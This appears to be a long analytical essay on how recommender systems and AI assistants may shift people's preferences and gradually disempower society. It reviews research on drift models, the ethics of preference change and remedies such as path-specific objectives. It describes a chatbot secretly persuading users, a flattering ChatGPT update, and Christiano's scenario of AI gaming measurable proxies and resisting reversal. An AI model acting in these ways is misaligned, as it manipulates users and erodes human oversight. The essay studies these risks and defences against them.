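Even if recommender systems shift a whole society's preferences in the same direction, that society may still be able to reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on machines does not imply either condition, since people still govern a city that depends on water pumps.

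### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment in *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. Their argument covers AI in general, including recommenders. They also presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than new experiments.

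Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but not automatically. These systems do so partly because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to run them. A government that relies on income tax, for instance, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

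With AI, the state and the economy could stop depending on people's work, even if people still voted and shopped. Managers and officials who kept people in roles that machines fill better would lose out to rivals who didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Wherever a system already rewards something bad for people, AI would pursue that reward more effectively than people had.

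In the last step, the three systems make one another worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, and more favorable laws and opinions then raise their profits. This is also the paper's answer to the objection that people would notice and coordinate. Voters might use the state to protect their jobs, but the same companies would be influencing both the state and the voters.

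The premise about need is plausible but incomplete. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, although pensioners vote and have working children. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) disputes the economic step. He argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. He expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands rather than all humans to lose it. In what he calls very rough notes, he guesses that all humans losing power even though engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

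However, ownership depends on the state to enforce it, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might not protect their shares. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. British kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution as well as slow change, so the example only partly supports the idea that control can be lost quietly.

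It may matter little to Ana whether twenty executives or nobody is in control, but it affects the chances of recovery. Executives who are still in control could change course, and others could pressure them to do so.

Sharma and colleagues describe a possible earlier stage, in which teams using AI assistants compete against teams without them. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, and the assistants distort their users' values, more and more important work will reflect those distorted values, even though a human signs it. The assistants' influence on individuals would then become influence on institutions. The conversations in the study do not show whether assisted teams are winning, or whether their work reflects different values from other teams' work.

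### Culture that machines select and carry

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, says that people increasingly understand how an economy or a state could stop serving them, but find it harder to see how a culture could. The essay treats ideas as things that evolve. They vary, some spread better than others, and people pass them on. Until recently, only people created, selected and passed on ideas. Recommenders now do much of the selecting, and chatbots increasingly write new variants and pass them on.

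A feed's selections can affect people who never open it. Suppose 10,000 people make restoration videos and the feed promotes the hundred with the longest watch time. The other makers copy those hundred, and the feed selects again. After a year, someone who never opens the feed may buy a tool-restoration book whose author learned the craft, and what counts as a good result, from the promoted videos.

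Ideas have also depended on the survival of the people who spread them. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and bring better herds, and tens of thousands starved. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that this limit on culture would weaken if machines did people's work, because a society could then prosper even while its ideas harmed its people.

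Harmful influence might also change faster than societies can adapt to it. Societies usually develop defences, which Kulveit and colleagues liken to antibodies, only after harmful ideas have hurt someone. People learned over many years to distrust letters from strangers promising a fortune. A system that could write and test a thousand versions of such a letter in a week might replace each version before anyone recognised it. A general rule, such as never sending money to strangers, would still protect people from every version.

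Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model a different danger, "cultural collapse", in which reliance on AI-generated content reduces variety and slows the accumulation of new ideas. This could happen alongside faster cultural change if feeds replaced one batch of near-identical material with another every week.

A cultural loss of control is harder to notice than an economic one. People know when they have lost a job, but someone whose wants have changed will probably judge the change by the new wants, as Vashti judged the Machine's music.

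Davidson replies that even if AI produced most of the culture, people with money would still decide what sold. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. This mechanism is real, but it relies on people recognising flourishing, and their idea of flourishing comes from the same culture. In Anderson's novel *Feed*, for example, teenagers copy people who have sores.

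One reader of the Xhosa essay complained that writing on gradual disempowerment is so abstract that its concrete mechanisms are either unconvincing or already well known. The reply gave the example of ideas so persuasive that everyone uploads their mind to a computer, which ends the human species. This scenario resembles the plot of *Friendship Is Optimal* and requires technology that doesn't exist, so it doesn't make the argument about recommender feeds more concrete.

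Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live more comfortably than today while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to survive. Recommenders that shaped culture could contribute to relative disempowerment by themselves. Absolute disempowerment would also require machines to displace people from the economy and the state.

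### Pursuing what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by considering which goals are easy to measure. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A system can learn to persuade Ana to vote for a candidate by trying different messages and counting the results, but it cannot learn this way to help her work out whether that candidate would bring about the society she wants. Likewise, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live a good life.

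Machine learning widens this gap because it makes the measurable goals much easier to reach. In Christiano's story, companies come to make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces raise people's sense of security by hiding their own failures, and legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems.

For a while, people notice problems and fix them. Kuaishou's engineers lowered the reward for content farms, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. Christiano expects fixes to get harder as systems grow more complex, until finding them also requires trial and error. For example, a video company might replace watch time with a satisfaction survey, then train a system to choose the survey questions. The original problem would return because that system would also need a measure of success.

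He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for some time, and experts would disagree in good faith. He expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would mostly aim at the wrong targets. States that slowed down sharply would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared delegating to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that didn't want people to undo the change.

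What platforms measure already differs from their goals. For example, Claude's users gave above-average ratings even to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Evidence is missing on whether such problems are getting harder to fix. Kuaishou and OpenAI fixed at least the problems their engineers had noticed, but two successes are too few to show a trend.

### Small harms before a sudden collapse

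In the half of Christiano's story about measurement, society loses control quietly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes a scenario in which many AI-related disruptions, none of them catastrophic, gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this accumulative risk, in contrast to decisive risk, in which one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe.

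Her thought experiment is set in 2040. AI assistants built into recommender systems steadily pressure people and adapt to their responses. Fabricated material has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets and start riots. Governments facing crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

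In her account, the recommenders help destroy the trust that people would need to recover from the blackout, though they don't cause the blackout itself. Feeds would therefore only have to make people suspicious of one another, not change what they want. But several other things would also have to go wrong, and each is uncertain.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic does show how quickly a shock can travel, but the research and vaccines that helped to contain it spread through the same connections, so they can also help with recovery.

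### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, in which feedback only reinforces the risks. Their scenarios leave out conflict, political organising, and what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems to be under threat.

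His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Professionals threatened by AI may be better placed to organise, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on its use. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to band together to defend it, which could lead to open conflict.

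Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. This change could happen before such an AI exists, and could redirect or stop its development. A widely believed warning about AI could prevent the outcome it describes, unlike a prediction from Demski's forecaster, which could come true because it was published.

Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform. This matters for the fifth claim, which requires that no outside group remains to correct the problem. A country that had limited its feeds could give others a comparison and perhaps help. However, several billion people already use the products of a few companies, so there may be fewer such outsiders than the number of countries suggests.

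Jedlička's charge about feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and argues that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage accumulates. She also asks how to detect the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues describe votes and consumer choices as corrective forces that weaken. Christiano, whom Jedlička does not discuss, predicted popular movements and explained why he thought they would fail. All of them expect some resistance, so the disagreement is about whether it would stay strong enough as the drift grew.

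Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently.

Reactance also depends on people noticing the influence. In Velez and colleagues' study, people became slightly less willing to keep using a chatbot that had secretly tried to persuade them, which fits Jedlička's account. But most of the people whose feeds Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked did not notice the change.

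Some resistance has already changed policy. The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks in December 2022, within two weeks of the chatbot's release. New York City's, the largest, followed in January 2023. Both districts acted without waiting for a disaster, and the adults who decided had formed their ideas of a good education before ChatGPT existed. New York lifted its block in May 2023, when its schools chancellor said that early fear had led people to overlook the technology's potential. The reversal may mean that resistance had faded, or that officials had corrected an overreaction.

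These blocks are weaker evidence about recommenders because they covered a chatbot rather than feeds, and teachers can notice a machine-written essay more easily than a change in what a pupil wants. A school district also loses little if its neighbours adopt AI faster, whereas a video app that gave up its recommender would probably lose viewers to a rival within weeks. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance should be weakest where competition is strongest. Meanwhile, adoption continued elsewhere, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The blocks show that one kind of institution could change course quickly, but not that correction is keeping pace overall.

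### When does correction keep up?

A small model makes the disagreement exact. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let x be a society's goal drift, from 0, where its institutions and culture go where people would send them on reflection, to 1, where people have no influence left. Each year something pushes drift up by s, and people correct a fraction c of the drift that exists:

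change in x per year = s − c·x

If c is constant, drift rises until correction equals the push, then stays at x = s/c. A push of 0.04 a year and a correction rate of 0.2 give a permanent drift of 0.20.

If drift weakens the ability to correct it, so that c = c₀(1 − x), the amount corrected each year is c₀·x(1 − x). This peaks at c₀/4 when x is one half. If s is greater than c₀/4, correction can never match the push, and drift continues until people have no influence. With c₀ = 0.2 a year, the threshold is 0.05 a year.

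Jedlička's reactance suggests that people instead push back harder as drift grows, which could be written as c = c₀(1 + x). Each case in the table starts from no drift, with c₀ = 0.2.

| Push per year (s) | Correction strengthens | Correction is constant | Correction weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Settles at 0.13 | Settles at 0.15 | Settles at 0.18 |
| 0.04 | Settles at 0.17 | Settles at 0.20 | Settles at 0.28 |
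| 0.06 | Settles at 0.24 | Settles at 0.30 | Never settles; reaches 1 after about 51 years |

Weakening the correction also creates a tipping point. With a push of 0.04, drift settles at 0.28, but if a war or a blackout suddenly drove it above 0.72, it would keep rising after the shock passed. Such a shock resembles Kasirzadeh's triggering event. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is closer to the bottom row, where no shock is needed.

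In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulates a more elaborate version in which attention-seeking systems keep institutions busy with visible crises, using up the money and expertise needed for long-term problems. Once these resources fall below a threshold, institutions cannot rebuild them. In the simulation, institutions reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with some common ones, so Sahoo concludes that such safeguards only delay the outcome.

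That conclusion depends on how strong the safeguards are. In the small model, increasing c₀ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the threshold to 0.075, so with a push of 0.06 the model settles at 0.28 instead of running away. Neither model is evidence about the real values, and both leave out much of what Jedlička emphasises, such as resistance that stays weak for years and then suddenly grows strong.

### Telling the cases apart

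A few years of data would not be enough to tell whether a society's ability to correct drift is weakening. With a push of 0.06, drift after five years is 0.19 if correction is constant and 0.20 if it is weakening. After twenty years, drift is 0.29 and 0.44 respectively, but by then the society with weakening correction has much less ability to act on the difference.

The speed of recovery could reveal the difference sooner. After a small disturbance, a society with constant correction removes about two-thirds of the extra drift in 1/c years, which is five years here whatever the push. If correction is weakening, the same recovery takes

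1 / (c₀√(1 − 4s/c₀))

years. That is about 8 years for a push of 0.03, 11 for 0.04 and 35 for 0.049, just below the threshold. Recoveries that keep getting longer would therefore be a warning. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within four days of starting to release it. If comparable mistakes took months to reverse in future, and the cause was not just that they were harder to spot, that would count in favour of weakening correction.

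Several years from now, researchers could also compare how hard parents and teachers press for limits on AI in the districts where pupils have used it most with how hard those elsewhere do. Less pressure in the high-use districts could mean that correction was weakening, or that the tool had turned out to be good for children. To tell which, the districts would need a standard that the tool had not shaped, such as how well pupils write and argue without it.

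Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how large a part humans play in the groups whose agreement settles a decision, and checking whether an organisation could return decisions to people if it had to. A news site could make the second check by switching off its recommender for one day a year and having its editors choose what every reader sees. If the editors managed this easily in the first year but could not in the tenth, the site would have lost some of its ability to correct course, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

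## When is changing someone's preferences wrong?

Before people can correct a drift in their values, they have to decide which changes are drift and which are growth. Changing someone's preferences can't be harmful in itself, since schools teach children to be patient and fair, and friends pass on their taste in music. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that public health work aims to change what people want, for example by making them want cigarettes less, and that its practitioners consider this legitimate.

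Kanwal and Tran also write that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a single weekend. They cite no study for this, but a slower version is easy to imagine. A year ago, Ana watched a few restoration videos a week and wanted to learn Spanish. Her feed, trained to bring her back, showed her more of these videos each month. Now she watches them every evening, spends her Saturdays looking for rusty tools at flea markets, and no longer cares about Spanish. She says she is happier than before. If an experiment established that the feed caused all of this, did the company wrong her?

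### Why her approval does not settle it

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off, according to the 2024 paper on changing reward functions by Carroll and colleagues. Ana's feed meets that standard, but so does the system that made Bob a conspiracy theorist, because Bob now approves of it.

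Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes its user wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The user has a free supply for life, so the desire is always met. If the best life were the one with the largest total of satisfied desires, addicting someone in this way would benefit them. Parfit thought hardly anyone would accept that. He suggested counting only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. Addicting someone would then usually be wrong because most people would prefer a life with neither the craving nor the drug. But counting only global desires doesn't help with Ana, because hers have changed too, and she now wants a life with a workshop in it.

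*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a purer case, in which the philosopher Richard Arneson can take a pill that replaces his desires and attachments with new ones. By assumption, the pill would make him better off on every subjective measure, and nobody would be deceiving him. If subjective wellbeing were all that mattered, he should take it. Anyone who thinks he has good reason to refuse must believe that his present attachments matter in a way that later contentment can't simply outweigh.

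People may also approve of their lives because they have stopped wanting what they could not get. The social theorist Jon Elster called preferences that adjust in this way adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman barred from a profession may come to say that she never wanted to join it. Similarly, a feed that offers Ana only dull Spanish lessons could lead her to stop wanting to learn Spanish. But adapting can also be sensible and involve no wrong, as when a runner with a ruined knee comes to love swimming.

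The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a stricter condition than Paul and Sunstein's: the person must judge the influence to be good both before and after it happens. Ana's feed probably fails this condition, since a year ago she would have welcomed a hobby but not the loss of Spanish. But the earlier self can also be a poor judge. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate living as a poet, and following his earlier wishes would mean keeping him in that life.

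### When no policy suits every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every version of the person that could come about. To check this, an analyst finds the policy with the highest expected total score for each version, using that version's preferences to score everything that happens from start to finish. If the same policy is best for every version, the situation is not ambiguous.

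Suppose the company can give Ana one of three feeds, and casual Ana and devoted Ana would score a week of each as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Feed | Casual Ana's score | Devoted Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mix | 6 | 3 |
| Mostly restoration | 2 | 9 |
| Restoration videos in Spanish | 7 | 5 |

Casual Ana does best with the videos in Spanish and devoted Ana with mostly restoration, so the situation is ambiguous. Better measurement would not resolve this, because the table already shows everything that either of them wants.

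Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average over a person's different selves. If casual Ana has weight w and devoted Ana has weight 1 − w, mostly restoration scores 9 − 7w and the videos in Spanish score 5 + 2w. Mostly restoration scores higher if w is below 4/9. Someone still has to choose w, and the table doesn't show whether it should be 0.4 or 0.5.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

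Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose users can change. In the table, "inaction" means a policy of never intervening.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What influence it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changes that raise later scores by more than they cost | Turns Bob into a believer against his initial wishes |
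| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any change that makes the final self rate everything highly | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever the starting self would rate highly | Can undo a later change of mind, or make the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment under inaction | Whatever those versions would rate highly | Gives up on improving how people would have developed anyway, and can still push Derek into poetry |
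| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have under inaction | None | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step | Changes that pay off at once, as clickbait does | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version, chosen as correct | Whatever that version would rate highly | Somebody has to choose the version |
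| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Only influence that no version rates below inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Ana's case shows the differences. Suppose the company must stick to one feed, a week of the mostly-restoration feed turns her into the devoted fan, and the other feeds leave her as she is. Under real-time reward, the mostly-restoration feed earns 2 in the first week and 9 in each later week, while the videos in Spanish earn 7 every week. The mostly-restoration feed's total moves ahead in the fourth week, 29 to 28. Under final reward, it wins 9 to 7 even if only the first week counts, because Ana scores that week as the fan she has become.

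If the neutral mix counts as inaction, the initial-reward, natural shifts, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD objectives can all lead to the videos in Spanish. This is a good result, but it depends on there being a feed that both versions of Ana prefer to the neutral mix. Without the videos in Spanish, ParetoUD would allow only the neutral mix, however much devoted Ana stood to gain from the alternative. The initial-reward objective also has the weakness seen in Bob's case. If the company had first asked Ana after she became devoted, the system would work against any renewed interest in Spanish.

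Privileged reward may not solve the problem. Vendrov and Nixon's version of it is what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. No real person is in that ideal condition, and Ana might reach a different conclusion depending on what she had watched while deliberating.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it may forbid nearly everything. Their examples are small and built to show that a failure is possible, so they don't show how often it would happen in a real product. The researchers are also less pessimistic than their table suggests, because people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it, and societies hold elections even though theorists have proved that no voting rule meets every reasonable demand.

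### Judging the change by how it happened

Other proposed tests look at how far the system moved the person and by what means.

One approach is to compare Ana with the person she would have become without the system. The result depends on the baseline, and researchers have used feeds in time order, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. Ana's feed changed her a great deal compared with having no app, but if a rival app would have made her equally devoted to cake decorating, her feed changed only which subject she became devoted to. The comparison measures influence, but it can't show that Ana would have been better off without the system, since she might have spent the year watching television she didn't enjoy.

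Kanwal and Tran turn this comparison into a condition called bounded influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline, which for teaching software might be a human tutor. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t,

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is a limit at any one time.

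Suppose that B is 1 and δ is 0.10, and that the feed moves Ana's interest in restoration 0.02 further from the baseline each week for five weeks, then holds it there. The distance never exceeds δ, but the running total reaches 0.30 after five weeks and 1.00 after twelve, so it exceeds the budget in week thirteen, two months after Ana stopped changing. Any lasting change, however small or welcome, would eventually exceed the budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but their formula limits Ana's distance from the baseline. Because the formula compares averages, it could also allow a feed that was equally likely to make her a fanatic or put her off restoration permanently. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

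Another standard is what Ana wants to want. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are ordinary wants, from higher-order desires, which are about which desires to have. Late one night last year, Ana wanted another video and wished that she didn't. By this standard, the feed was working against her that night. Today she is glad to be someone who cares about old tools, so the change as a whole passes. But a year of watching people praise their craft may have produced that gladness too. In a partial answer summarised by Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argues that most changes affect first-order desires, and that people can still judge those changes as long as their higher-order desires don't change too. A diary from last year in which Ana hoped to make more things with her hands would therefore be better evidence than what she says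 now.

Many people would object most strongly to influence that is hidden or bypasses reasoning. Ana's feed partly fails this test. She could see every video, but not why the app chose it. Some videos gave her reasons she could check, for instance that a repaired plane cuts better than a cheap new one, but autoplay at midnight worked because she was tired. The secret instruction in Velez and colleagues' chatbot would also fail the test if a company had used it commercially. It barely changed anyone's opinion, but an attempt to manipulate can be wrong even when it doesn't work. However, much ordinary influence also bypasses reasoning. Children, for example, come to love the food and songs they grow up with without being argued into it.

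Kanwal and Tran propose a narrower safeguard for beliefs, under which a system should not worsen the factual errors that preferences depend on. If Ana took up restoration because the feed had convinced her that most hobbyists make a living from it, she would have a complaint even if she loved the work.

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The legitimacy of a change, like that of a government, depends on the process behind it, not on whether the new values are good. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she proposes that it depends largely on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, someone who suspects that jazz has something to offer and listens for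 weeks until they love it has changed legitimately, but someone whom a cult drugs and pressures into loving jazz has not.

Ammann also considers someone whom a recommender has made obsessed with jazz, and finds the case mixed. Ana's case is similar. Nobody forced her, and she could have closed the app any evening. But she never set out to explore restoration, the company chose the direction for its own reasons, and watching late into the night made it harder to stop. This account doesn't fit every good change. New parents cannot stop halfway, though many of them chose to begin.

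Of these tests, Ammann's comes closest to treating human control as the ability to notice, judge and correct. It also identifies Ana's best complaint. She may have no reason to regret the hobby, but she never had a chance to see that she was losing interest in Spanish and decide whether to allow it.

### Protecting values can freeze them

A system that protected Ana's preferences from last year too strictly would harm her in a different way. It would keep offering Spanish lessons and hold back restoration videos, even if she would have come to love restoration through a friend. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this risk, called value lock-in, with a mathematical model built at Google DeepMind.

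In the simplest version, a user has an assistant that keeps a record of the user's values. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user moves a fraction w towards the values that best fit the surrounding society, and is also pulled a fraction α towards the assistant's record, which is always a little out of date. If society changes at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind it by

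lag = v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence. It doubles to 0.08 when α is 0.1 and reaches 0.24 when α is 0.5. The user has little chance of noticing, because the distance between user and assistant settles at v/λ, or 0.02, whatever the value of α. Users in the model decide how much to rely on the assistant by looking at that distance, so they keep trusting it while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

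The effect can spread to institutions. If institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people learn from society, change in the model proceeds at half its original speed when an assistant has no influence, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

An assistant that updates faster does less damage. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag at α = 0.1 from 0.08 to about 0.05. But a faster assistant would also adopt sooner any tastes a feed had just given its user, so protecting against lock-in can weaken protection against manipulation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest instead that the assistant reduce its pull whenever the user has fallen behind society. The assistant would then need to know which values fit society best, which comes close to choosing a privileged version of the person.

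The model contains no data about real people, and its results depend on treating a good fit with society as a benefit. By that measure, someone who opposed slavery in a slaveholding society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be a moral duty, and they don't offer the model as an ethical standard. The model still shows that an assistant with no incentive to change people can hold them back by continuing to follow their past preferences.

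### Values drift without AI too

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI deserves special blame for changing human values. His essay *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, they argue that nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that most things it might want would lead it to kill everyone. Hanson objects that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. A common reply is that AI might change faster. He answers that culture already changes values quickly, and that he sees no reason to measure that speed in years rather than in how much the people or machines concerned live through.

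If he is right, Ana's great-grandchildren may hold values she would dislike whether or not anyone builds another feed. But in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson treats cultural drift as a threat to civilisation in its own right. He argues that people who fear value change should fear it from every source.

A reply in *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* accepts that values may drift but questions the need to rush. If humanity could have a billion years ahead of it, taking more than the next ten to understand value drift before allowing much of it would be a small sacrifice. The reply also concedes that this pause could become lock-in on the largest scale, never ending and permanently stifling the future.

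Hanson's argument is strong against anyone who wants to preserve today's values merely because they are today's, but weaker against Ana's complaint. She changed within a year, not over generations, so she is still alive to object to what she lost. The source of the change also matters. Languages and religions usually change through many people who answer, copy and resist one another. But a company that chooses what a feed optimizes for can move millions of people in a direction that none of them proposed and few could have argued against.

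## What could limit the influence?

Engineers could stop rewarding a recommender for changing its users, or rank items by something other than clicks. Lawmakers and courts can make companies offer different feeds or remove features that keep people watching. Researchers have tested most of the technical remedies only on simulated users. The legal remedies apply to real products, but the strictest protect only minors.

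### Penalising changes in taste

Better Spanish lessons could earn Ana's app the same engagement as a shift in her tastes towards restoration. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues designed a penalty that tells the two apart. It scores each item by the person's present tastes, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed on a path that the designers consider safe. Any gap between the first score and the other two counts against the system:

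penalised score = e − ⅓(e − s) − ⅓(e − n)

Here e is the score by present tastes, s the score by starting tastes and n the score by tastes on the safe path. (The paper adds the three scores with equal weights, which ranks items in the same way.)

Suppose that Ana's tastes would have stayed at (0.6, 0.8) on the safe path, but the feed has moved them to (0.8, 0.6). A restoration video then has an e of 0.8, but its s and n are both 0.6, so its penalised score is 0.67. If Ana's tastes had not changed, a better lesson would score 0.8 on all three measures and receive no penalty.

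The researchers mainly judge safety against how users' tastes would change under random recommendations, which is a debatable baseline. Logs don't record users' tastes or how those tastes would have changed under other recommendations, so the method also needs a model of users. The researchers trained one on 7,500 simulated histories to infer tastes from choices. It could then predict how users would change under a new recommender before anyone deployed it.

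| Policy | Score by present tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.) Measured by the total, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic policy, and the myopic policy did 40% worse than penalised reinforcement learning. Penalised reinforcement learning had been trained on this same total, so its lead shows that training can reduce such shifts in the simulation, but doesn't show that the total is a good measure of what people value.

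The researchers trained the policies in the table on the simulation's true rules. When they used the learned model of users instead, penalised reinforcement learning still reached 15.52. However, the model overestimated the total for unpenalised reinforcement learning, the policy that was most important to detect, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the two policies correctly, so it could have been used as a warning, but a real company would have no true figure to check it against.

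The penalty applies to any departure from the safe path, including a hobby that Ana is glad to have. It also reduced engagement, measured by present tastes, from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Real people's preferences may be harder to shift than those of simulated users, in which case a company would lose less engagement by adopting the penalty. But even a small loss may matter to a company, since Kuaishou fully launched a system whose test had shown a gain of 0.45% in how often people opened the app.

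### Hiding the incentive from the system

A simpler remedy is to train the recommender only for the next click. This removes the direct reward for changing Ana's later behaviour, but it doesn't prevent the drift that happens even when the system doesn't look ahead. In the table, this myopic policy served people's original tastes much less well than either penalised policy.

The incentive can also return if an outer program keeps copying the most successful recommenders. Krueger and colleagues proposed a defence called context swapping, in which several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and switch environments after every step. In their prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates gives up half a point now, and whichever learner arrives next collects the benefit. Cooperating therefore doesn't make a learner more likely to be copied.

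Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both simple tests. The main exception was the setup with only ten learners and a comparison after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well on the toy news site.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the news-site experiment and suggested why. Swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first, so readers' interests changed less. Later it made their recommendations more accurate, which changed those interests more. Each recommender also eventually returned to the same copy of the users, so swapping weakened the incentive without removing it. A company would face a further difficulty because it cannot copy its users and would have to rotate its models among different groups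 of people.

### Ignoring rewards that come through the user

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different remedy: let the system plan far ahead, but give it no credit for rewards it obtains by changing the user. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

Their method starts with a diagram of causes. If arrows lead from the system's action to Ana's tastes and from her tastes to the reward, the system has an incentive to control her tastes. Training then works as if the arrow into her tastes did not exist. Let U be the total reward, a the action under consideration, and Z(a) the user's state after that action. Ordinary training and the path-specific objective value the action as follows:

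ordinary value = U(a, Z(a))

path-specific value = U(a, Z(ā))

Here ā is a default action, such as a random recommendation. If restoration videos would raise Ana's score for the next one from 0.6 to 0.8, ordinary training uses 0.8, while the path-specific objective uses 0.6, assuming that the default would have left her tastes unchanged.

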